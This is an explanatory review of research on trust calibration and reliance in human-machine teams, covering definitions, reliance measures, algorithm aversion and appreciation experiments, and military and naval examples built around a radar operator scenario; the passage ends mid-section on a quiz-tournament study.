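# Trust calibration in human-machine teams: reliance on algorithms, data quality and the division of work

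## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how reliable that machine is under the current conditions. It matters because people sometimes follow a machine that is wrong or ignore one that is right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research to the 1980s, when early studies of computer-based decision aids found users accepting clearly incorrect or irrelevant advice. Here, an aid is any machine in a team that detects, classifies, recommends or acts, whether a simple alarm or an AI model.

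A radar operator on a warship, for example, sees a track on her console. A track is a sensor system's record of one moving object, including its position, speed and assigned identity. An automated aid compares the radar signals the object emits with an emitter library, a stored set of descriptions of known radars and radios. It finds a match with an enemy fighter and labels the track hostile. The operator has perhaps a minute to pass the label on, check it or overrule it.

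In everyday talk, "trust" could mean several different things here. The aid's trustworthiness is how often it labels tracks correctly, in these waters and with this library, whatever the operator thinks of it. Her trust is an attitude, the expectation that the aid will help her. Her reliance is what she does with the label. The three can easily diverge. She may doubt the label and pass it on anyway because eleven other tracks need her attention. Or she may think highly of the aid and still ask for a second check because the object might be an airliner.

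### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. Both conditions matter. If the operator could read the markings on the aircraft, there would be no uncertainty, and if a wrong label had no consequences, she would not be vulnerable. It would make little sense in either case to ask whether she trusts the aid.

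Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They often don't, because workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the aid on and the operator's confidence in her own judgement come between her opinion of the aid and her use of it.

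Lee and See argue that trust should rest on three bases, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. Performance is what the aid does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. An operator who has watched the aid label forty tracks correctly on exercise knows something about its performance. If she also knows that it matches pulse patterns against a library that nobody has updated since spring, she knows something about its process. If she knows that its designers had open ocean in mind, while she is working under a busy civil airway, she knows something about its purpose.

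According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, though much of their evidence comes from studies of trust between people. The same is plausible for machines. If she has only the record, one bad label damages her trust in everything the aid does, but if she understands why it failed, she can discount its labels for that type of radar and keep using it for the rest.

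In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for poor reliance on automation, "misuse" for relying on it too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. These are now commonly called over-reliance, which means following an aid when it is wrong or failing to check it when it needs checking, and under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people left working around it. Abuse can lead operators to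 rely on automation too much or too little, so it would be unfair to blame them for every case of poor reliance.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

For Lee and See, calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. (Calibrated confidence is something else, a property of the aid: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right.)

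Calibration alone is a fairly weak standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aid labels 95% of tracks correctly in calm conditions, 80% in heavy rain and 50% under jamming, when an enemy transmits signals to drown out or distort what the radar receives. The operator meets each condition equally often and always assumes that a label has a 75% chance of being right. Her trust matches the aid's average reliability, but she is too wary in calm conditions and badly overconfident under jamming, when misplaced trust matters most.

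Her trust has no resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also describe specificity, which has two forms. With high functional specificity, she would trust the part of the system that measures speed separately from the part that assigns identity. With high temporal specificity, her trust would fall when the jamming starts and recover when it stops, instead of following the aid's long-run record.

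Functional specificity requires a way to divide up what the machine does. Most later work uses the division in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose what to do or carry out the action, with a different degree of automation at each stage. These stages mirror a four-stage model of how people process information, according to PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers. On the warship, receivers collect pulses and form them into tracks (gathering), software matches the pulses against the library and proposes an identity (analysis), a planning tool might recommend firing, jamming or waiting (choice), and a weapon system might carry that out (action). In the case above, the aid handles the first two stages and the operator handles the others. A wrong label does little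 harm while she has the time and means to question it. If the machine also makes the choice, the same wrong label leads to a recommendation to fire.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, much of which engineers developed for radar, gives an exact way to describe how well a person or an aid decides whether a track is hostile. Each decision by an aid has four possible outcomes. If the track is hostile, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the track is harmless, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

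The evidence that a track is hostile can be treated as a score. Scores for harmless tracks scatter around a low average and scores for hostile tracks around a higher one, forming two bell curves that overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the results as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity depends on the sensor, the data and the algorithm, whereas the threshold, the score above which the aid raises an alert, is a setting that someone chose.

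The base rate, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present, decides what a given threshold feels like to work with. Take 1,000 tracks of which 10 are hostile, and an aid with a d′ of 2 (again invented):

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile tracks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
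| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 9 of 10 | 305 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 8 of 10 | 157 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 3 of 10 | 6 | 33% |

The aid is equally good at telling hostile from harmless in every row, but at the middle setting the operator gets about nineteen false alarms for each real one. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common route to disuse, often arising because whoever traded them against omissions had not considered the base rate. An operator who begins to ignore such an aid is right that most of its alerts are false, but she will also miss the eight hostile tracks it would have caught. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, since it leaves seven of the ten hostile tracks undetected. Only better sensitivity improves both columns at once.

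The same vocabulary applies to the operator's own task, which is to tell the aid's right labels from its wrong ones. She can get better at this, or she can merely become more willing to accept whatever label the aid gives her. A good measure of reliance has to distinguish between these two changes.

### Measuring reliance

Many measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Eight reported one such measure, how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported another, how often participants changed their answer after seeing its advice.

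Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that does. The person answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict, and exactly one of them is right, enter the calculation:

- Relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice.
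- Relative self-reliance = initially right answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice.

Suppose an operator classifies 100 tracks as hostile or not. Her initial answer and the aid's advice are both right on 60 tracks and both wrong on 10. On another 20, her initial answer is wrong and the aid is right. She corrects 15 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 15/20 = 0.75. On the last 10, her initial answer is right and the aid is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. She usually accepts good advice, but she also abandons more than half of her right answers when the aid is wrong.

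Compare her with two colleagues who see the same tracks, make the same first judgements, and change nothing where they and the aid already agree:

| | Errors corrected, of 20 | Right answers kept, of 10 | Final agreement with the aid | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 15 (0.75) | 4 (0.40) | 91% | 79% |
| Operator B | 20 (1.00) | 9 (0.90) | 91% | 89% |
| Operator C | 11 (0.55) | 0 (0.00) | 91% | 71% |

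All three operators agree with the aid on 91 tracks after changing their minds 21 times, so a supervisor who looked only at agreement could not tell them apart. But their accuracy differs. The aid alone gets 80 tracks right, and each operator alone gets 70. With the aid, B does better than either, A does slightly worse than if she had accepted every label, and C gets only one more track right than when working alone.

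The 70 tracks on which operator and aid agreed from the start are excluded because, Schemmer and colleagues argue, when all the answers match nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on herself. Under the older way of counting, which keeps those tracks, Operator A would be counted as following right advice on 75 of 80 tracks, or 94%, mostly because she had already reached the same answer. She would also be counted as over-relying on the aid on the 10 tracks where both were wrong, although the aid changed nothing there.

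The ratios discard most of the data, and the better the aid, the fewer wrong labels remain from which to estimate self-reliance. Four out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69. The ratios also require a first answer given without the aid. Experimenters can arrange that, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but when a console displays the label together with the track, there is no unaided answer to record.

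Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people can rely more on AI advice without reporting more trust in it. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI model that was right on half of the 16 reviews chosen. For some participants, the words that had most influenced the model were also highlighted. In that group relative AI reliance was 38.87%, against 29.59% without the highlighting, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.45% against 71.87%). Average trust ratings on a seven-point scale were also similar, at 4.40 and 4.45. The difference in AI reliance only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the result needs replication before anyone depends on it.

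The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led participants to correct more of their errors than explanations that listed influential features did, but also to keep fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. The intervals around both effects are wide, but a lower threshold for accepting advice would produce this pattern. Even a measure that accounts for correctness can mislead if it combines everything into one number. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice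 from wrong.

### Disputes over appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Some of this is only a difference in vocabulary, but some of it affects what counts as success.

Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, compare the two definitions that AI researchers cite most. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two by having the person weigh how trustworthy the aid seems against the perceived risk of doing without it. They call trust appropriate when the person makes the decision that the real odds support. An operator might judge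 the aid's reliability perfectly but underrate her own skill, and so follow the aid when she would have done better alone. Her trust would be well calibrated by Lee and See's definition but inappropriate by Wisniewski and colleagues' standard. The second assessment seems more useful for preventing wrong decisions, though it no longer isolates what she thinks of the aid.

According to Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that merely matches the system's trustworthiness does not meet this condition. An operator might trust an aid to the right degree only because its display looks expensive. If the aid's library then falls out of date, the aid gets worse but her trust stays the same. The usual test is therefore to vary how trustworthy the aid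 is and see whether reliance changes with it, since a match at a single moment can't show what caused the trust. In practice, the causal condition requires much of what Lee and See meant by temporal specificity, and also requires that the person's trust track the aid for the right reason.

That test uses reliance as a stand-in for trust, and researchers dispute whether it should. Wisniewski and colleagues accept use as a measure of trust only where researchers control outside factors such as workload. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The relationship is real, but too weak to make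 the questionnaire a good substitute for observing what people do. Nobody knows what reliability a trust rating of 4.4 out of 7 corresponds to either, so researchers mostly just check that people trust a more reliable aid more than a less reliable one.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on calibration and found that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. They also found no field studies. Reliance may be a tolerable proxy for trust in a quiet laboratory with one task on the screen, but it probably isn't on a warship with twelve tracks, where the operator may be following the aid just to keep up.

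Benk and Sokol question calibration as a general goal. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and an AI model correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. Well-calibrated trust in the model did not help, because the shortest path was the wrong thing to ask about. They argue that calibration assumes that someone can say which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the options and goals are already known. They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and think that researchers have applied calibration well beyond them, in medicine, policing and finance, without checking whether the assumptions hold.

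They respond to the objection that calibration merely needs better mathematics by noting that the existing formal treatment, which is based on statistical decision theory, assumes known utilities and so works only once the problem is settled. They also concede that people will keep judging decisions by their outcomes and that trust has some relevance. Their argument is conceptual and isn't tested by experiment. It seems right about the limits of calibration, which still applies wherever the aid can be factually right or wrong. The label "hostile" on the radar operator's screen only partly meets that condition. It can mean that the track is an enemy fighter, which investigators can often establish afterwards, or that the pilot means to attack, which is a question that may have no answer yet.

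## Does trust decide whether people adopt an algorithm?

Trust only partly decides whether people adopt an algorithm. Buying a system, starting to use it and continuing to use it after an error are separate decisions, and trust matters more in some than in others. A navy bought the radar operator's aid, her superiors told her to use it, and her own opinion of it began to matter mostly after she had seen it make a mistake.

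An organisation buys a system for what it expects to gain, which for armed forces is often an advantage over an opponent or fewer people in danger. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) quotes the US Air Force's chief of staff as expecting "a critical advantage" for whichever military masters human-machine teaming. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate that supply convoys would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk if unmanned trucks followed a crewed one. Neither reason depends on whether soldiers trust the machines. The buyers do need some trust in the supplier and the test results, but they won't operate the system themselves.

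The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 Max was adopted because of that kind of trust. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes how Boeing moved the engines on an existing aircraft, which changed how it flew, and added the software to make it fly like the older model. This spared Boeing the cost of certifying a new aircraft and retraining pilots. In this account, Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing. Then erroneous sensor readings led the software to put two aircraft into repeated dives, and everyone on board died. Whether the pilots trusted the software played no part in these events. The software was not AI, but the same thing could easily happen with AI.

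### Use without trust

People can also start using an aid without trusting it, because they have been ordered to or because they don't know it is there. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, notes that military radios and radars already use machine-learning algorithms to manage their frequencies, and that the average user may never notice. Mayer also expects people to depend on machines because there will be too much data to process in time without them. The operator with twelve tracks on her screen already depends on a machine for this reason.

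Usefulness can have the same effect. Christianson and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 82% of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, while more people than ever were using AI in search engines, phones and cars. Some of those people may trust the particular product while distrusting "AI", but many probably just find it convenient.

Liability could make people more or less willing to follow an algorithm. Konaev and colleagues report that the US Defense Department's AI principles make humans responsible for what AI systems do. An operator who expects blame for ignoring a "hostile" label has a reason to pass it on even when she doubts it. But in a 2013 study, Shaffer and colleagues found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person, which gives a doctor a reason not to use a good aid. The effect presumably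 depends on whether an organisation treats following the aid or ignoring it as the lapse.

Experiments can remove the orders, the workload and the blame, and see what people choose.

### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five such experiments. In the first, 361 participants played university admissions officers. They read real business students' application data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's later performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

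The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how far off those were. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

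The model's forecasts were better than the participants', though far from perfect. Among people who saw both, the model's average error in the practice round was about 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for their own forecasts, and in the paid round the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on their own forecasts.

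The result also held for a different task, in which participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues compared only these people with those who had not seen the model perform, the difference was significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

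Participants' ratings suggest that they lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

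Some of that lost confidence was warranted. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected 15. The true number was 6. But experience also made people too pessimistic about the model's average error. Those with no experience guessed 5.1 ranks, close to the true 4.3, while those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5.

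Even then, the people who guessed that the model would be off by 6.5 ranks guessed that they themselves would be off by 8.3, so they expected the model to be more accurate. Their estimates of accuracy don't fully explain their choices. Across the experiments, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

One possible explanation is the belief that people improve and formulas don't. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If they are right, a formula's past errors are a better guide to its future errors than a person's are. But practice did not visibly help in the first experiment, where the average human error was 26.7 percentiles among people practising alongside the model and 26.6 among all participants in the paid round.

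### A small power to adjust

If people dislike being stuck with a formula's errors, they may accept the formula once they can change or overrule its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with 288 participants, who forecast school pupils' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule it completely for 10 of the 20 pupils.

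The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.0 on average, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3. The final forecasts therefore stayed close to the model's, and people who could adjust them made smaller errors than people who could not.

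Giving people more freedom to change an algorithm's forecasts can cancel the benefit of getting more people to use it. In the airline version, 77% chose the model when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, but as a group they were no more accurate than people who had been offered the unchangeable model. Their changes to the forecasts offset the gain from wider use.

In all these experiments, participants chose whether to start using a model after hearing its average error but before seeing it miss on any particular pupil. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, examined whether people continue using a model. Participants first used the model, with or without the power to adjust it, then learned how they had done and chose a method for a second round. Those who had been able to adjust the model kept more confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to keep using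 it.

It's not obvious how this applies to the radar operator. Someone can adjust a forecast from 62 to 60, but she can't make a small adjustment to a track labelled "hostile" unless the display shows a probability. If she can only replace the label, she is closer to the participants who could overrule the model outright, and they gained little or nothing in the airline task.

### Preferring algorithmic advice

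Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appear to have found the opposite. They measured how far people move towards advice, with a quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight on advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Half of them read that the number came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm was an average. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 143 would have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice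 and to 149 with the people's.

The same thing happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21), and even when they predicted how attractive or funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for judgement and decision-making, to predict this last result. On average, they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

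This "appreciation" is only relative to advice from another person. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates, which were much better evidence than their own single guess. According to Logg and colleagues, they should have adopted its number, but their average weight on advice was 0.34. They gave more weight to the algorithm than to a randomly chosen person (0.24), but they under-relied on both.

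### Why the results differ

The two groups of researchers asked different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked what happens after people see an algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues compared algorithmic with human advice before anyone had seen either perform. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, too, people who had seen nothing either preferred the model or were indifferent. Their own results and those of the 2018 follow-up can be put side by side:

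| Task | Alternative to the algorithm | What people knew about its errors | Share choosing the algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' percentiles | Own forecasts | Average error | 32% (laboratory), 47% (online) | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 |
| Pupils' percentiles, adjustable by 2 | Own forecasts | Average error | 68% | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | Average error | 47% | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 |
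| Airline passengers | Own estimate | Nothing | 66% | Logg and colleagues |
| Airline passengers | Another participant's estimate | Nothing | 88% | Logg and colleagues |

On the airline task, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over themselves when they knew nothing about its errors, and 47% did when they knew its average error. The pay and the number of forecasts also differed, so the comparison only suggests that just hearing an algorithm is imperfect may put some people off using it. However, Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred an expert system's output after seeing it err.

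The last two rows separate distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own judgement. Participants' confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves (2.86 out of 5) than in a stranger (2.53). Some of what looks like algorithm aversion is therefore overconfidence. Overconfidence can't explain all of it, because in one of the 2015 experiments the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and seeing the model err still made participants less likely to use it.

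Expertise seems to reduce the use of any advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they are better described as resistant to advice than as averse to algorithms. When the advice was labelled as algorithmic, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. That finding rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave just a 12% chance to an event that occurred. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise.

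Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual (d = 0.27, where d is a difference in standard deviations). If either condition was not met, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). By this account, the radar operator should be fairly open to an aid that matches pulses against a library, and much less open to one that is meant to predict what a particular pilot intends.

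Perceived capability also explains an apparent exception in medicine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that had seemed to show that patients always preferred a human. They found that this was true only when the human and the AI had equal records, and that patients clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. This seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments, in which people saw a model outperform them and still avoided it. The results may differ because reading a summary of a good record is different from watching a model make individual errors.

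People may also judge AI more favourably when nothing depends on their answer. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a separate meta-analysis that distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice among decision-makers. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when participants only evaluated answers to economic questions. Logg and colleagues' participants did change their own estimates, some for a chance at a bonus, so appreciation can affect behaviour too. But questionnaires probably overstate how ready people are to use AI.

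*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a preprint covering five studies with 1,351 participants, notes that most of the evidence on algorithm adoption comes from one-off decisions. In its first study, experienced participants who were asked to advise others favoured whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Users could therefore adopt an aid that is slightly better on nine tracks and disastrously wrong on the tenth, and reject one that is slightly worse on most tracks but prevents the rare disaster.

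### Stated willingness in the armed forces

Most evidence on military attitudes comes from asking people. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment on US military attitudes to working with AI-enabled machines, which it presents as the first experimental evidence on the subject. Willingness depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so a single question about trusting AI would miss much of what shapes it. Schneider and Macdonald (2017) had earlier found that troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, though drone operators disputed this. If the finding holds, vulnerability may be the reason, since the same soldiers might be happy with a drone when they are not under fire.

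General surveys are less informative. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. They also cite an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. If the ranking can change that much with the question, it is a poor basis for predicting which country's troops will use an aid. Konaev and colleagues also found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust in human-machine teams directly. Most try to build trust into the system through features such as explainability.

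None of these surveys compared what people said with whether and how they later used a working system. Logg and colleagues' test of national security professionals comes closest, because it measured how much participants changed their forecasts. But the reward was a chance to win an iPad, and nobody's safety depended on the forecasts.

Organisational problems partly explain why algorithms are bought but not used. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command, examines difficulties the Army might have in pairing soldiers with AI for particular tasks. It compares the problem with building a small unit, where soldiers learn to recognise one another's silhouette and gait in the dark, and staff officers learn a commander's style over time. If the comparison is right, the Army can't buy this familiarity along with the software. The study expects civilian experience to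 help only after substantial adaptation. The Atlantic Council similarly argues that military AI is advancing faster than the testing and training troops would need to trust it in combat.

### Why naval analysts accept or reject tools

Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, collected accounts of real systems from people with experience of naval intelligence. They asked each participant to recall an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. This produced nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it, which a research team then coded for about a dozen possible factors:

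| Factor | Stories of gaining trust (of 4) | Stories of losing trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the tool did and why | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the job | 3 | 3 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |

Nine recollections can't show how common any of this is, and nobody compared them with records of use. They are more useful as descriptions of how people come to accept or reject an algorithm.

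Endorsement appeared only in stories of gaining trust. One analyst trusted a tool a little before using it because he was joining a team he trusted, which already used it. Colleagues can get a person to start using a tool, but it then has to prove useful. Another analyst expected a tool to help but lost trust in it after learning that it rested on bad assumptions and seeing its answers. A third described a tool as so essential that "if I can't use this tool it's a mission failure for me". It would be hard to tell from usage alone how much that analyst relied on the tool out of trust and how much out of necessity.

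In the stories of lost trust, people often could not tell whether a result was wrong. A ship's captain did not know whether he could safely override a navigation tool's recommendations. Search-and-rescue planners put poor data into another tool and could not find the errors in its output because they did not understand the method.

Dorton and Harper also recount an incident similar to the radar operator's. On an aircraft carrier training off Virginia, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the aircraft could not be there. The software was set to label each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the watchstander did not know this and took the label for the software's best guess. The officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section,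 and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. Afterwards, the watchstander was afraid to make decisive calls. People who rely on an aid can lose credibility when it is wrong, which gives them a reason to avoid it or to stop reporting decisively, however accurate they think it is.

Not everyone who saw a tool fail gave it up. One collector of signals intelligence found that his system classified signals poorly but was good at pointing out ones a person might have missed. He understood why it went wrong, so he kept using it to find signals but did not depend on it to classify them.

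## How well do people match their reliance to a machine's reliability?

People match their reliance to a machine's reliability only roughly. In most experiments they follow correct advice more often than wrong advice, but sometimes only slightly. The signals collector who used his system to find signals, but not to classify them, had learned where it failed. Participants in experiments usually spend two hours or less with an aid, and many never learn which of its answers were wrong.

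### How over-reliance arises

Over-reliance often starts because the aid's answer arrives before the operator has formed her own. Without an aid, the radar operator would work out a track's identity from its speed, height, course and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. With an aid, the label "hostile" is already on the screen, and she only has to decide whether anything is wrong with it, which takes less effort.

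She is therefore likely to stop searching sooner. If the speed and height fit a fighter, she may never check whether the track is following a civil airway. This is automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

The label also affects how she interprets later evidence. A missing IFF reply seems to confirm that the aircraft is hostile, although airliners don't answer military codes either. If the aircraft turns away, she can explain that as a manoeuvre. Someone who started without a label might have weighed both facts differently.

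When an aid has been right for a long time, checking it seems wasteful. Suppose it mislabels one track in 200 and each check takes 30 seconds. The operator would spend 100 minutes checking for every error she found, with eleven other tracks waiting. Skipping most checks might be sensible if errors did little harm, but here one wrong label could mean firing on an airliner. Skipping checks becomes complacency when she checks less often than the failure rate and the stakes require. She can't tell from daily experience that she is checking too little, because a skipped check does no harm until the aid is wrong.

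The resulting errors are either omissions, in which the aid gives no alert and the person fails to act, or commissions, in which the person acts on wrong guidance (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both in 1999. Omissions are probably harder for the operator to catch, because without an alert she has nothing to disagree with.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation with constant and varying reliability in 1993, and later research has supported the idea that steady success makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids that switched between high and low accuracy. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the aids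 differed in both steadiness and average accuracy, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

A more reliable aid can still be safer when its operator misses a larger share of its errors. For example, if one aid is wrong on 2% of tracks and its operator misses 60% of the errors, 12 errors per 1,000 tracks go uncorrected. If another aid is wrong on 10% of tracks and its operator misses 20% of the errors, 20 go uncorrected.

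### How under-reliance arises

People learn to ignore an aid that gives many false alarms in much the same way that they learn not to check one that has long been accurate, because in both cases they learn from experience to see checking as a waste of time. When most alerts are false, an operator who investigates each one will usually find nothing, so she may start to respond later, look more briefly, and eventually stop looking and assume the alerts are wrong. With an accurate aid, she also skips the check but assumes the label is right.

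An obvious error can have the same effect much faster, as when people abandoned forecasting models after seeing them make mistakes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded such decisions in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption could lose the team points and barred all its members from answering. Teams could therefore mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

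One question began with a description of a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. The AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

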